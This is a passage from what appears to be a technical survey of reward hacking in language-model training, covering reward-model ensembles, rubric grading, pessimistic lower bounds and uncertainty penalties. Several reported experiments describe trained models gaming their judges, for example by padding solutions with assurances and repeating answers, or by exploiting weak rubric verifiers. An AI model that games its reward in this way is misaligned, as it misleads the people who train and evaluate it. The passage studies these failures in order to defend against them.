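An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute to run as one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *WARM* by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores, which leaves a single model to run. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to have weights compatible enough for the averaged model to work. In a summarization experiment, a language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single, unaveraged reward model.

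The saving depends on shared pretraining, though, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles with shared pretraining were less robust. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested weight averaging in a setting where the reward models had learned to prefer answers with an unwanted bias. Under PPO, the share of biased answers rose much faster with weight averaging than with two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking. Under best-of-n, biased answers became more common as n increased with all three reward models.

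Other ensembles share most of a network among their members and duplicate only a small part. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that put several output layers on one common network, and others that give each member its own small set of added weights (LoRA adapters). In one comparison it cites, the adapters protected better against reward hacking. As a baseline, *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) used another variant, which takes the lowest score among several output layers to moderate the reward during PPO.

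### Judges from different model families

More recent experiments have mostly found the same pattern as Eisenstein and colleagues, even when the judges differ in far more than their random seeds. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers directly, and accuracy rose from around 30% to over 90%.

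When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with assurances, such as calling its result "the only logical conclusion", and to repeat the final answer over and over. They then averaged the log probabilities of four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, because the model found phrases that raised the scores from most of the evaluators.

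The averaging rule was already fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only 0.29. One very low probability therefore greatly reduces a solution's score. The collapse suggests that such low probabilities were too rare on the winning phrases to help.

Afrin and Shihab, whose formulas separate shared from private errors, also tested panels of real reward models. Two small language models each wrote up to 32 candidate answers per prompt, and panels of up to four reward models chose among them. The largest panel combined two DeBERTa models with a Gemma and a Mistral model. A separate judge from the Llama family served as the measure of true quality on 200 test prompts. By that measure, the four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent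 ones.

| Answers written by | Judges | Overstatement of the chosen answer | Shortfall from the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 4 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Going from one judge to four cut the overstatement in the panel's scores by 33% and 46%, but the shortfall in the quality of its choices by only 10% and 16%. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from the Llama judge's errors, since a candidate it overrates will look like a missed opportunity. The comparison also involves only one panel of each kind, so the particular judges may matter as much as their number.

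In Afrin and Shihab's test on 120 mathematics problems, the minimum and the variance penalty each picked only one more correct answer than the mean.

### Rubrics with many criteria

Developers now often grade open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of written criteria for each prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies. A rubric resembles an ensemble in that fooling the model on one criterion gains only part of the reward. But the same model usually checks all the criteria, so its mistakes can affect many of them.

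In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but had no role in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as satisfied but all three panel models rejected.

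| Verifier used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Language models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier about as much as the smaller model did.

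The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Both gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic. Combining the two therefore seems unlikely to cancel many of their errors, though the similar proportions don't prove that they misjudged the same answers.

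Faults in the rubrics themselves also remained despite better verification. With the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who assessed overall quality without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria test whether an answer mentions something, so adding material can satisfy several of them at once. The criteria then share an error, just as reward models do when they all give higher scores to long answers.

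Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. In their largest experiment on science questions, the gold score peaked near step 200 in all three runs, then fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric, 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria dropped and 16.4 points with 50% dropped. Dropping criteria raised the peak by only about two points, so the main benefit was a slower decline.

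Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If three criteria measure the same thing and the method drops each with 50% probability, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which improved the gold score further at the same dropout rate.

### Better judges and trusted answers

A developer with a fixed budget could use one better judge instead of several cheaper ones. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics against single judges of different sizes. With a half-billion-parameter policy and judges from the Qwen2.5 family, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers rose during training by 98% of the largest possible rise for a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 82% for a 3-billion-parameter judge and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter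 judge.

Factors other than size also mattered, since a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters reached 67% and an OLMo judge with 7 billion reached 85%. Even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted wrong answers, typically fluent solutions with every step correct except the final sum. Wang did not test panels, but if every judge on a panel accepted fluent mistakes, averaging their judgments would correct few of them.

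*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses a few prompts to set the weight of each reward model in an ensemble. The method samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with a trusted measure, and adjusts the weights to favour the best answers. A weight can become negative, so a model that reliably scores wrong answers higher is still useful. The method improved robustness on mathematics and on questions about images.

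Even with the best weights, correlation between the models limits an ensemble's accuracy. In the simplified case that Wang and colleagues solve exactly, the models choose between two answers and are all equally reliable. If each is right 84% of the time and their scores have a correlation of 0.4, four models together are right 91% of the time, and adding more cannot raise this above about 94%. Four uncorrelated models would be right 98% of the time.

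Trusted answers helped more when they were used in the reward itself. Rentschler and Roberts showed their evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, and accuracy stayed stable through the long training run that had otherwise ended in collapse. With correct answers for only 1% of prompts, accuracy declined slightly. These runs used a single evaluator, whereas adding three more evaluators had not kept accuracy stable. School mathematics is a favourable case, however, because each problem has a single numerical answer. Developers have no equally easy way to establish what counts as good medical advice or a good summary.

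## Pessimism: optimizing a lower bound on the proxy

Experimenters tried the two pessimistic rules for ensembles, the minimum and the variance penalty, mainly as practical tools. Theoretical work, mostly from outside language modelling, shows what a pessimistic score can guarantee and under which conditions.

### The basic guarantee

Suppose a proxy gives answer y the estimate r̂(y). Suppose also that we have a margin u(y), and that the true value r(y) always lies within u(y) of the estimate. The lower confidence bound is the bottom of that interval:

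r̂(y) − u(y)

Let ŷ be the answer with the highest lower bound, and let y° be any rival. Then

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − u(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y°) − u(y°) ≥ r(y°) − 2u(y°)

The first step holds because the true value of ŷ is at least its lower bound, and the second because ŷ has the highest lower bound. The third holds because the rival's estimate is at most u(y°) below its true value. The true value of ŷ is therefore at most 2u(y°) below the rival's.

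The guarantee doesn't depend on the margin of the chosen answer. It stays useful even if an optimizer searches through any number of strange answers with huge margins, as long as some good answer has a small margin.

If ŷ is instead the answer with the highest estimate, the same steps give only

r(ŷ) ≥ r(y°) − u(y°) − u(ŷ)

Now the loss depends on uncertainty about the answer the optimizer selected. That uncertainty is often large, because answers with wide error margins can be overrated the most.

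For example, suppose answer A has an estimate of 5 with a margin of 0.5, and answer B has an estimate of 6 with a margin of 4. A developer who goes by the highest estimate picks B, which might be worth only 2 while A is worth 5.5. The lower bounds are 4.5 for A and 2 for B, so a pessimistic developer picks A and gets at least 4.5. But B might be worth 10 and A only 4.5, in which case the pessimistic developer loses 5.5 points by picking A. This is within the guarantee, under which the loss can be as large as 8 when the rival answer has a margin of 4.

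Standard methods for training on preferences maximize the estimated reward as if it were exact, with or without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates this with two options whose estimates are almost equal, where the slightly higher estimate is far more uncertain.

### Learning from a fixed record

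This reasoning is central to offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed record of past actions and rewards and can't try anything new. Learning treatment rules from old patient records is one example. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why the highest estimate does badly there. If y* is the best option and ŷ the one with the highest estimate, the loss is at most

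[r̂(ŷ) − r(ŷ)] + [r(y*) − r̂(y*)]

If the estimates are unbiased, the second bracket averages zero, because which option is best doesn't depend on the data. The first bracket tends to be positive, because the data that produced the errors also determined the choice.

Suppose there are 100 useless actions with a true value of 0, each tried once, and one good action with a true value of 1, tried 100 times. If a single trial has a standard deviation of 1, the highest reward from a useless action will be about 2.5, while the good action's average will be close to 1, so picking the action with the highest estimate almost always picks a useless one. Error margins that hold for all 101 actions at once with 95% probability are about 3.5 for an action tried once and 0.35 for the good action. Subtracting these margins gives a lower bound of about −1 for the useless action with the highest reward and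 0.65 for the good action, so picking the action with the highest lower bound picks the good one.

Jin and colleagues extend the guarantee to decisions with several steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a margin at each one. The loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path that the best policy (rule for choosing actions) would take. Other reinforcement learning algorithms add this margin instead, as a bonus to encourage exploration. The bonus is useful when an algorithm can try uncertain actions and learn from the results, which an offline algorithm cannot do.

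The data therefore need to cover only what the best policy would do. In the linear models that Jin and colleagues analyse, the loss then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded runs, even if the data are thin elsewhere. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) shows that without pessimism, a guarantee may need data that are informative about every policy, because any of them could be badly overrated.

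Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) extended the argument to human preferences in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer, which is roughly what the last layer of a reward model computes. They use human comparisons to estimate the weights and to construct a region around the estimate that contains the true weights with high probability. A policy's pessimistic value is the lowest average reward it would get under any weights in the region.

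The region is narrow along features that often differed between the compared answers, and wide along the rest. If annotators only compared answers of similar length, the data contain little information about the value of length, so a policy that writes very long answers receives a large penalty.

With n comparisons and good coverage of the best policy, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). No method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. The policy that maximizes the estimated reward has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four possible answers in which that policy's average loss is at least 0.1, however many comparisons the developer collects.

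Comparisons show only differences between scores, which causes the same problem here as when combining reward models. If all answers share some feature, no comparison can show its weight, and the margin around any absolute score becomes unlimited. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure each policy against a reference answer, preferably one typical of the data, so that the unknown weight cancels.

### How coverage limits every method

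For language models, the record usually consists of answers that the starting model wrote. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how well these answers cover a target policy by the coefficient

C = average of (probability under the target policy / probability under the starting model)

where the average is over the target policy's answers. If the target policy always gives one particular answer, and the starting model gives that answer once in a hundred times, C is 100. A high coefficient means poor coverage.

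Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on the starting model's answers. An answer with probability 1/C contributes 1/C of its squared error to that mean, so its error can be as large as ε√C. With ε = 0.04 and C = 100, the proxy can be wrong by 0.4 on such an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it is accurate on typical answers.

Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method, including pessimism, has a worst case in which it loses at least ¼ε√C, which is 0.1 in this example and 0.2 if C rises to 400. Pessimism can keep an optimizer away from errors on rare answers, but it can't identify which rare answers are good.

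Best-of-n does worse than this limit requires. As n grows, it samples rarer answers, and a proxy that is accurate on typical answers can still have large errors on rare ones. Huang and colleagues prove that the true score can then decline. They also give a pessimistic alternative that achieves the best possible guarantee and, with its caution parameter fixed, doesn't get worse as n grows.

### From the mean to the minimum

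Modern reward models don't come with reliable intervals, so developers often estimate uncertainty from the scores of an ensemble. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a cautious score from the whole distribution of those scores.

Let p be the distribution of possible rewards r for one answer, such as equal weight on the score from each ensemble member. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any distribution q that makes the answer look worse, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between q and p. (This β is a price and has nothing to do with the β of the overoptimization curves.) The adversary minimizes

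average of r under q + β × KL(q, p)

To solve this, define Z as the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let q* be the distribution p(r) exp(−r/β)/Z, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Writing out the logarithms shows that, for every q,

average of r under q + β × KL(q, p) = −β log Z + β × KL(q, q*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and the last term is zero when q = q*. The lowest value the adversary can reach is therefore

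−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average under p. Its name in finance is the entropic risk measure.

The familiar ensemble rules are special cases of this formula. As β grows, the adversary changes the weights less, and the score approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to the variance penalty, μ − σ²/(2β). For other distributions the variance penalty is only an approximation, because it leaves out terms for skewness and heavy tails.

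Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 3 and the other two give it −1, while all ten give a second answer 1.5. The first answer's scores have a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 2.56. The second answer scores 1.5 under every rule because its scores don't vary.

| β | Weight the adversary puts on the two low scores | Exact score of the first answer | Score with the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
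| No limit (mean) | 20% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 36% | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.35 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | nearly 100% | −0.68 | −4.2 |

The mean ranks the first answer higher. At β = 1, both cautious rules rank the rival higher. At β = 2, the two rules rank the answers differently, because the variance penalty understates the effect of the two low scores. At β = 0.2, the variance penalty gives the first answer −4.2. No model scored that answer below −1, so no reweighting of the ten scores could produce that figure.

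Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles. With five models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%, and the terms the penalty omits are even harder to estimate. They also propose setting β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in training, which would leave one fewer setting to tune. But with the KL weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, the variance would get a weight of 50. Hahami and colleagues accept that the two settings have different roles and may need different values.

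A Bayesian derivation in the same paper leads to the opposite sign, β log E[exp(r/β)]. At β = 1 this gives the first answer a score of 2.78, because uncertainty now raises the score. Uncertainty about a score therefore doesn't justify caution by itself. The justification has to come from the adversary, and an optimizer that searches for overrated answers behaves somewhat like one.

### Planning for several possible goals

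Pessimism can also apply to the goal itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants. In its example, a robot should reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths and without crossing grass. The designer never thought about lava, so the written reward doesn't penalize it, and a robot that maximizes this reward may drive through it.

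The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Formally, the probability of a written reward is proportional to

exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the training environment)

where β, a third use of the letter, measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward. The training environment contained no lava, so candidates that penalize lava heavily and candidates that ignore it fit the evidence equally well.

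The robot samples a set of these candidates and chooses the route whose lowest reward over the set is highest. The candidates differ wherever the training environment gave no information, unlike reward models that share a bias from their training data. In small simulated grid worlds, this planner largely avoided lava, including when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It did less well when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types. The candidates were all simple weighted sums of the sensor readings, but the written reward then depended on the classifier's labels, which are not such sums.

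Here too, the worst case needs a common reference point. If a designer sets the features of one action to zero, its reward is zero under every candidate, and the planner will choose it unless another action is better under all of them. The planner would reject an alternative worth 10 points under 99 candidates and −1 under the last. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Setting the starting position's reward to zero makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. Comparing routes with average behaviour in the training environment worked best in their tests.

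The paper lists three limits of the method. The set of candidate rewards must include one close to the true reward, the model of the designer leaves out systematic mistakes, and a planner that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as dangers, such as lava.

### When the interval is wrong

The proof of the basic guarantee applies the interval to two answers, the rival and the chosen one. The rival can be an ordinary answer, but the optimizer may choose any answer it can reach, so the interval has to hold for all of them. If the estimate for even one of them exceeds the true value by more than the margin, a strong search may find that answer.

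Intervals that are each right 95% of the time are not enough, because about 50,000 of them would fail among a million answers. If the errors are normal, making all the intervals hold at once is fairly easy. For a 95% chance that none fails, the margin has to be about 3.5 standard deviations for 100 answers and 5.5 for a million. It is much harder to know the standard deviation for outputs unlike anything in the training data, where ensembles tend to understate it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) therefore requires a penalty that is small on typical answers and large on atypical ones.

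A penalty based on disagreement among an ensemble's members can't correct errors they all share. If every member overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores agree and the answer gets no penalty.

Margins based on coverage, like those of Zhu and colleagues, can penalize an unfamiliar answer that every model overrates, because they don't depend on disagreement between models. But they account only for a shortage of data. If annotators consistently favour long answers, more comparisons narrow the interval around the wrong value, and the lower bound rises towards it.

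The labels used to train reward models can also make their uncertainty estimates less reliable. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual labels record only which answer was preferred. A 51% preference and a 99% preference may therefore get the same label.

### What caution gives up

Pessimism is not always the best rule, even with correct intervals. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared three rules for choosing an option based on a fixed dataset: take the one with the highest estimate, the highest lower bound or the highest upper bound. In the worst case, all three come within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible loss.

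The rules perform differently on individual problems. If the record covers a good option well, the lower bound will usually select it, while the upper bound may select a bad option that nobody has tested. If the record covers only bad options, the lower bound selects one of those, and the upper bound does better by selecting an untested one.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the first situation is more common. If the record covers a random m of k options well, the lower bound has a better guarantee than the upper bound with probability at least

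1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

This is 50% when the record covers one of two options, and 99.6% when it covers five of ten. Records of language model outputs are probably favourable too, since a competent starting model often writes acceptable answers.

To justify pessimism more formally, Xiao and colleagues judge each rule's loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value. Under this criterion, losses count for little when the data barely cover the best option. Pessimism does badly in those cases, so only people who already think such losses matter less will find the justification persuasive.

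There is a stronger objection to pessimism for someone who trusts their prior beliefs. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that choosing the option with the highest posterior mean, its average value after combining prior beliefs with the data, gives the smallest expected loss of any policy, including pessimistic ones. This is because that choice has the highest expected value in every situation, and therefore on average.

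The result requires a correct prior. The useless action showed a reward of 2.5 in its only trial. Under a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, its posterior mean is 1.25, which is higher than the well-tested action's 0.99. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the posterior means are 0.50 and 0.96, so the well-tested action wins. Pessimism can protect against a wrong prior, but it forgoes gains when the prior is right.

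How much pessimism gives up depends on the form it takes. Keeping the optimized model close to its starting model is a kind of pessimism, as Zhu and colleagues note, because it keeps outputs in the region where data are plentiful. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative. It discourages all unusual answers to the same degree, including ones that are better than anything typical. Subtracting a separate margin from the proxy's score for each answer can in principle avoid penalizing unusual answers on which the proxy is still accurate.

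A KL penalty may also make an explicit lower bound unnecessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that learning with the plain estimate is about as efficient as with optimistic or pessimistic methods if training includes such a penalty and the model can represent the true preferences. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of weight λ, the ideal policy can't change any answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/λ), so the coverage coefficient can't exceed this factor either.

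This offers less protection as the optimization gets stronger. The factor is 2.7 at λ = 1, about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and more than 10⁴³ at λ = 0.01. In the theorem for models that keep collecting new comparisons, the bound on the total loss is proportional to the same factor, so it guarantees almost nothing when the penalty is weak.

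## Experiments with pessimism in language models

A pessimistic score needs a margin of error. Ensembles can provide one but take a lot of compute, and researchers have also found ways to get one from a single reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the model outputs an uncertainty estimate along with each answer's score. It is hard to find an estimate that is large where the score is wrong.

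### Limiting how far selection can drift

One sign of uncertainty is that an answer is rare under the starting model. Huang and colleagues, who proved that such answers can make best-of-n worse as n grows, also calculated how the loss depends on n. As before, C is the coverage coefficient of the target policy and ε the proxy's root mean squared error on the starting model's answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-n loses at most

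C/n + ε√n

compared with the target. The first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because the sample also contains rarer answers. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at about n = 160, where it is 0.19. At n = 10,000 it is 1.0, which guarantees nothing.

Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so reducing the proxy's error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the guaranteed loss by a factor of about 100.

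The trouble is that n controls both how many answers the developer looks at and how hard the proxy is optimized. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic alternative separates the two by giving each answer the probability

(probability under the starting model) × max(0, (proxy score − t)/b)

where b sets the degree of caution and t is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and b = 0.02. Then t is 0.8, so answers scoring below 0.8 are never chosen, and the multiplier rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of 0.8 to 10 at a score of 1. No answer can become more than ten times as likely as before, however many the developer samples. Best-of-1,000 can make the top answers almost 1,000 times as likely.

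This rule maximizes the average proxy score minus b(C′ − 1)/2, where C′ is the coverage coefficient of the optimized policy itself. The rule is pessimistic because the proxy's average error on that policy's answers is at most ε√C′, so penalizing C′ penalizes how large that error could be.

In practice, the algorithm samples n answers to estimate t. It then goes through a sample one answer at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first it accepts. With a suitable b, the loss is at most a constant times ε√C, or about 0.03 in the example if the constant is ignored. With b fixed, accuracy that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall as n grows, but not below that level. The best b depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know.

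The measured gains were smaller than the theory might suggest. Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 answers per question and compared the pessimistic rule with best-of-n at n = 8,192, using the best b for each comparison. With the small model Phi-3-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the pessimistic rule raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 26.7% over the starting model, against 21.7% for best-of-n. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the pessimistic rule had no advantage (41.5% against 41.7% for best-of-n). Many of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. On school mathematics with a weaker reward model, best-of-n showed the familiar rise and fall in accuracy as n grew, while the pessimistic rule kept improving.

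Huang and colleagues suspect that the tests favoured best-of-n. Their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. Grading whole proofs instead of final answers might show a larger difference.

### Prediction error as a penalty

To avoid penalizing all rare answers alike, Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty separately for each answer. They train a small network to predict the numbers that one of the reward model's middle layers computes for an answer, using ordinary, unlabeled answers from the language model as training data. The network should predict well on answers like those it was trained on and badly on others, so they use its squared prediction error as the penalty.

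The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching situations where its predictions fail.

Yu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a small reward model called OASST. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 (competition problems) and BigBench-Hard (reasoning tasks outside mathematics). Each cell gives the accuracy at 512 samples, with the best accuracy at any sample size in brackets.

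| Benchmark | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak by about three points and removed most of the decline that followed. On the other two benchmarks, selection worked best without the reward model.

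On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was worse than random scoring. Random scores would have kept best-of-n accuracy level at every sample size, but accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as the sample grew, so the highest-scoring answers in a large sample were almost always wrong. Subtracting a margin only reduced the score's influence and could not fix a score that tended to be higher for wrong answers. Removing the score altogether doubled accuracy from 11.0% to 22.1%.

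Selecting by the penalty alone, though, picks the most typical answer without estimating quality. It works only if typical answers are right more often than unusual ones. That is plausible for a competent model on exam questions, but the method would not help to find an exceptionally good essay.

Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer after a special marker. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

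Two further tests show what the penalty depends on. When the predictor was trained on the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they also predicted well on unfamiliar answers.

Yu and colleagues also prove that their method beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model. The proof assumes that the learned and true rewards agree on the features of typical answers and differ only on other features. A reward model that overrates length on typical answers would violate this assumption.

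### Distance from the training data

A developer can also compute uncertainty from e, the list of features that a reward model's last layer weighs to produce its score, without training another network. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a margin proportional to

√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where the matrix M adds up the products of the features over all answers in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. Suppose there are two features, which never occur together, and their squared values add up to 10,000 and 4. An answer with one unit of the first feature gets a margin of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. An answer with one unit of the second gets 1/√4, or 0.5, because the data contain little evidence about that feature's weight.

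Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate with a 7-billion-parameter proxy and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. During training, the margin grew as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. The margin tracked this gap better than the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did, especially on summaries.

They then trained language models against the worst set of feature weights that the data allowed. The same weights had to apply to every answer, so this is less pessimistic than subtracting a margin from every score, which in effect assumes the worst weights for each answer separately. The training also compared each output with a reference answer. GPT-4 and human labellers together judged the resulting model's summaries, which won 75% of comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 18%. Against a version of PPO that also used the reference answers, the model won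 55% and lost 39%, so the references probably account for much of the improvement.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use a reward model that passes each answer through an information bottleneck, a noisy layer trained to keep information about human preferences and discard everything else. In this layer, answers that GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking lay far from the starting model's answers, a pattern that did not appear in an ordinary reward model. The researchers therefore penalize each answer for its distance from the average of the starting model's answers, scaled by how much those answers vary in each direction. They prove that this penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism.

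In tests on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, GPT-4 usually preferred the method's responses to those produced with ensembles or KL penalties. With Llama 2 on prompts about being helpful, the full method won 45.5% of comparisons against an ensemble that used the minimum score and lost 16.7%. Most of that advantage came from the new reward model, since the full method won only 28.2% of comparisons against the same reward model without the distance penalty and lost 24.2%. The penalty helped more on prompts that tested for harmful answers, where the full method won 39.2% and lost 16.3%.

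Some uncertainty estimates come with a statistical guarantee, but optimization undermines it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to output a range of scores, then use held-out examples to adjust the range's width. This technique, called conformal prediction, can guarantee that the range contains the true score at least 90% of the time, for example. The proof requires new answers to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Once training has changed the language model, its answers generally do not meet this condition. The width may still be a useful warning, and Pan and colleagues use it to give uncertain answers less influence on training, which reduced reward hacking in their experiments.

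### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do without an explicit uncertainty estimate. They start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimize

(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers) + weight × prediction error on human comparisons

Each fine-tuning step takes the answer that the current reward model scores highest out of 64 and lowers its score relative to the reference answers. If the human comparisons support a high score, lowering it makes the model worse at predicting them, and the last term counteracts the change. Scores without such support fall. The reward model therefore becomes pessimistic mainly about answers that an optimizer would select but that the human comparisons don't support.

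The researchers then used PPO, with and without a KL penalty, to train a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared these summaries with ones written by people. Before PPO, the smaller model's summaries won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
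| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Training without a KL penalty collapsed with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. But the best result was only 0.6 points better than the standard method, so pessimism replaced the KL penalty without clearly improving on it. Each row also describes only the end of a run, so quality may have peaked earlier.

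The gain was clearer when the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results, so the true score was known. The pessimistic method reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty. As in other synthetic experiments, this design cannot reveal errors that the labels introduce.

### How the tests compare

| Experiment | Strongest optimization | Penalty weight | Judge of quality | Tests outside the training material |
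|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | best-of-n, n = 8,192 | best value for each comparison | correct answers | no penalty to train |
| Yu and colleagues | best-of-n, n = 512 | several values compared on GSM8K | correct answers | two harder benchmarks |
| Miao and colleagues | PPO without a KL penalty | can be guided by the share of outliers | GPT-4 | two further sets of prompts |
| Xu and colleagues | PPO without a KL penalty | value from earlier work | Qwen2.5-32B; known true score for film reviews | none |

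The best-of-n results are the easiest to trust because responses are checked against correct answers, so a response cannot score well through its wording alone. They also involve the weakest optimization. By the usual formula, 512 samples correspond to a KL divergence of at most 5.2 nats and 8,192 samples to at most 8.0, and the language model never adapts to the penalty.

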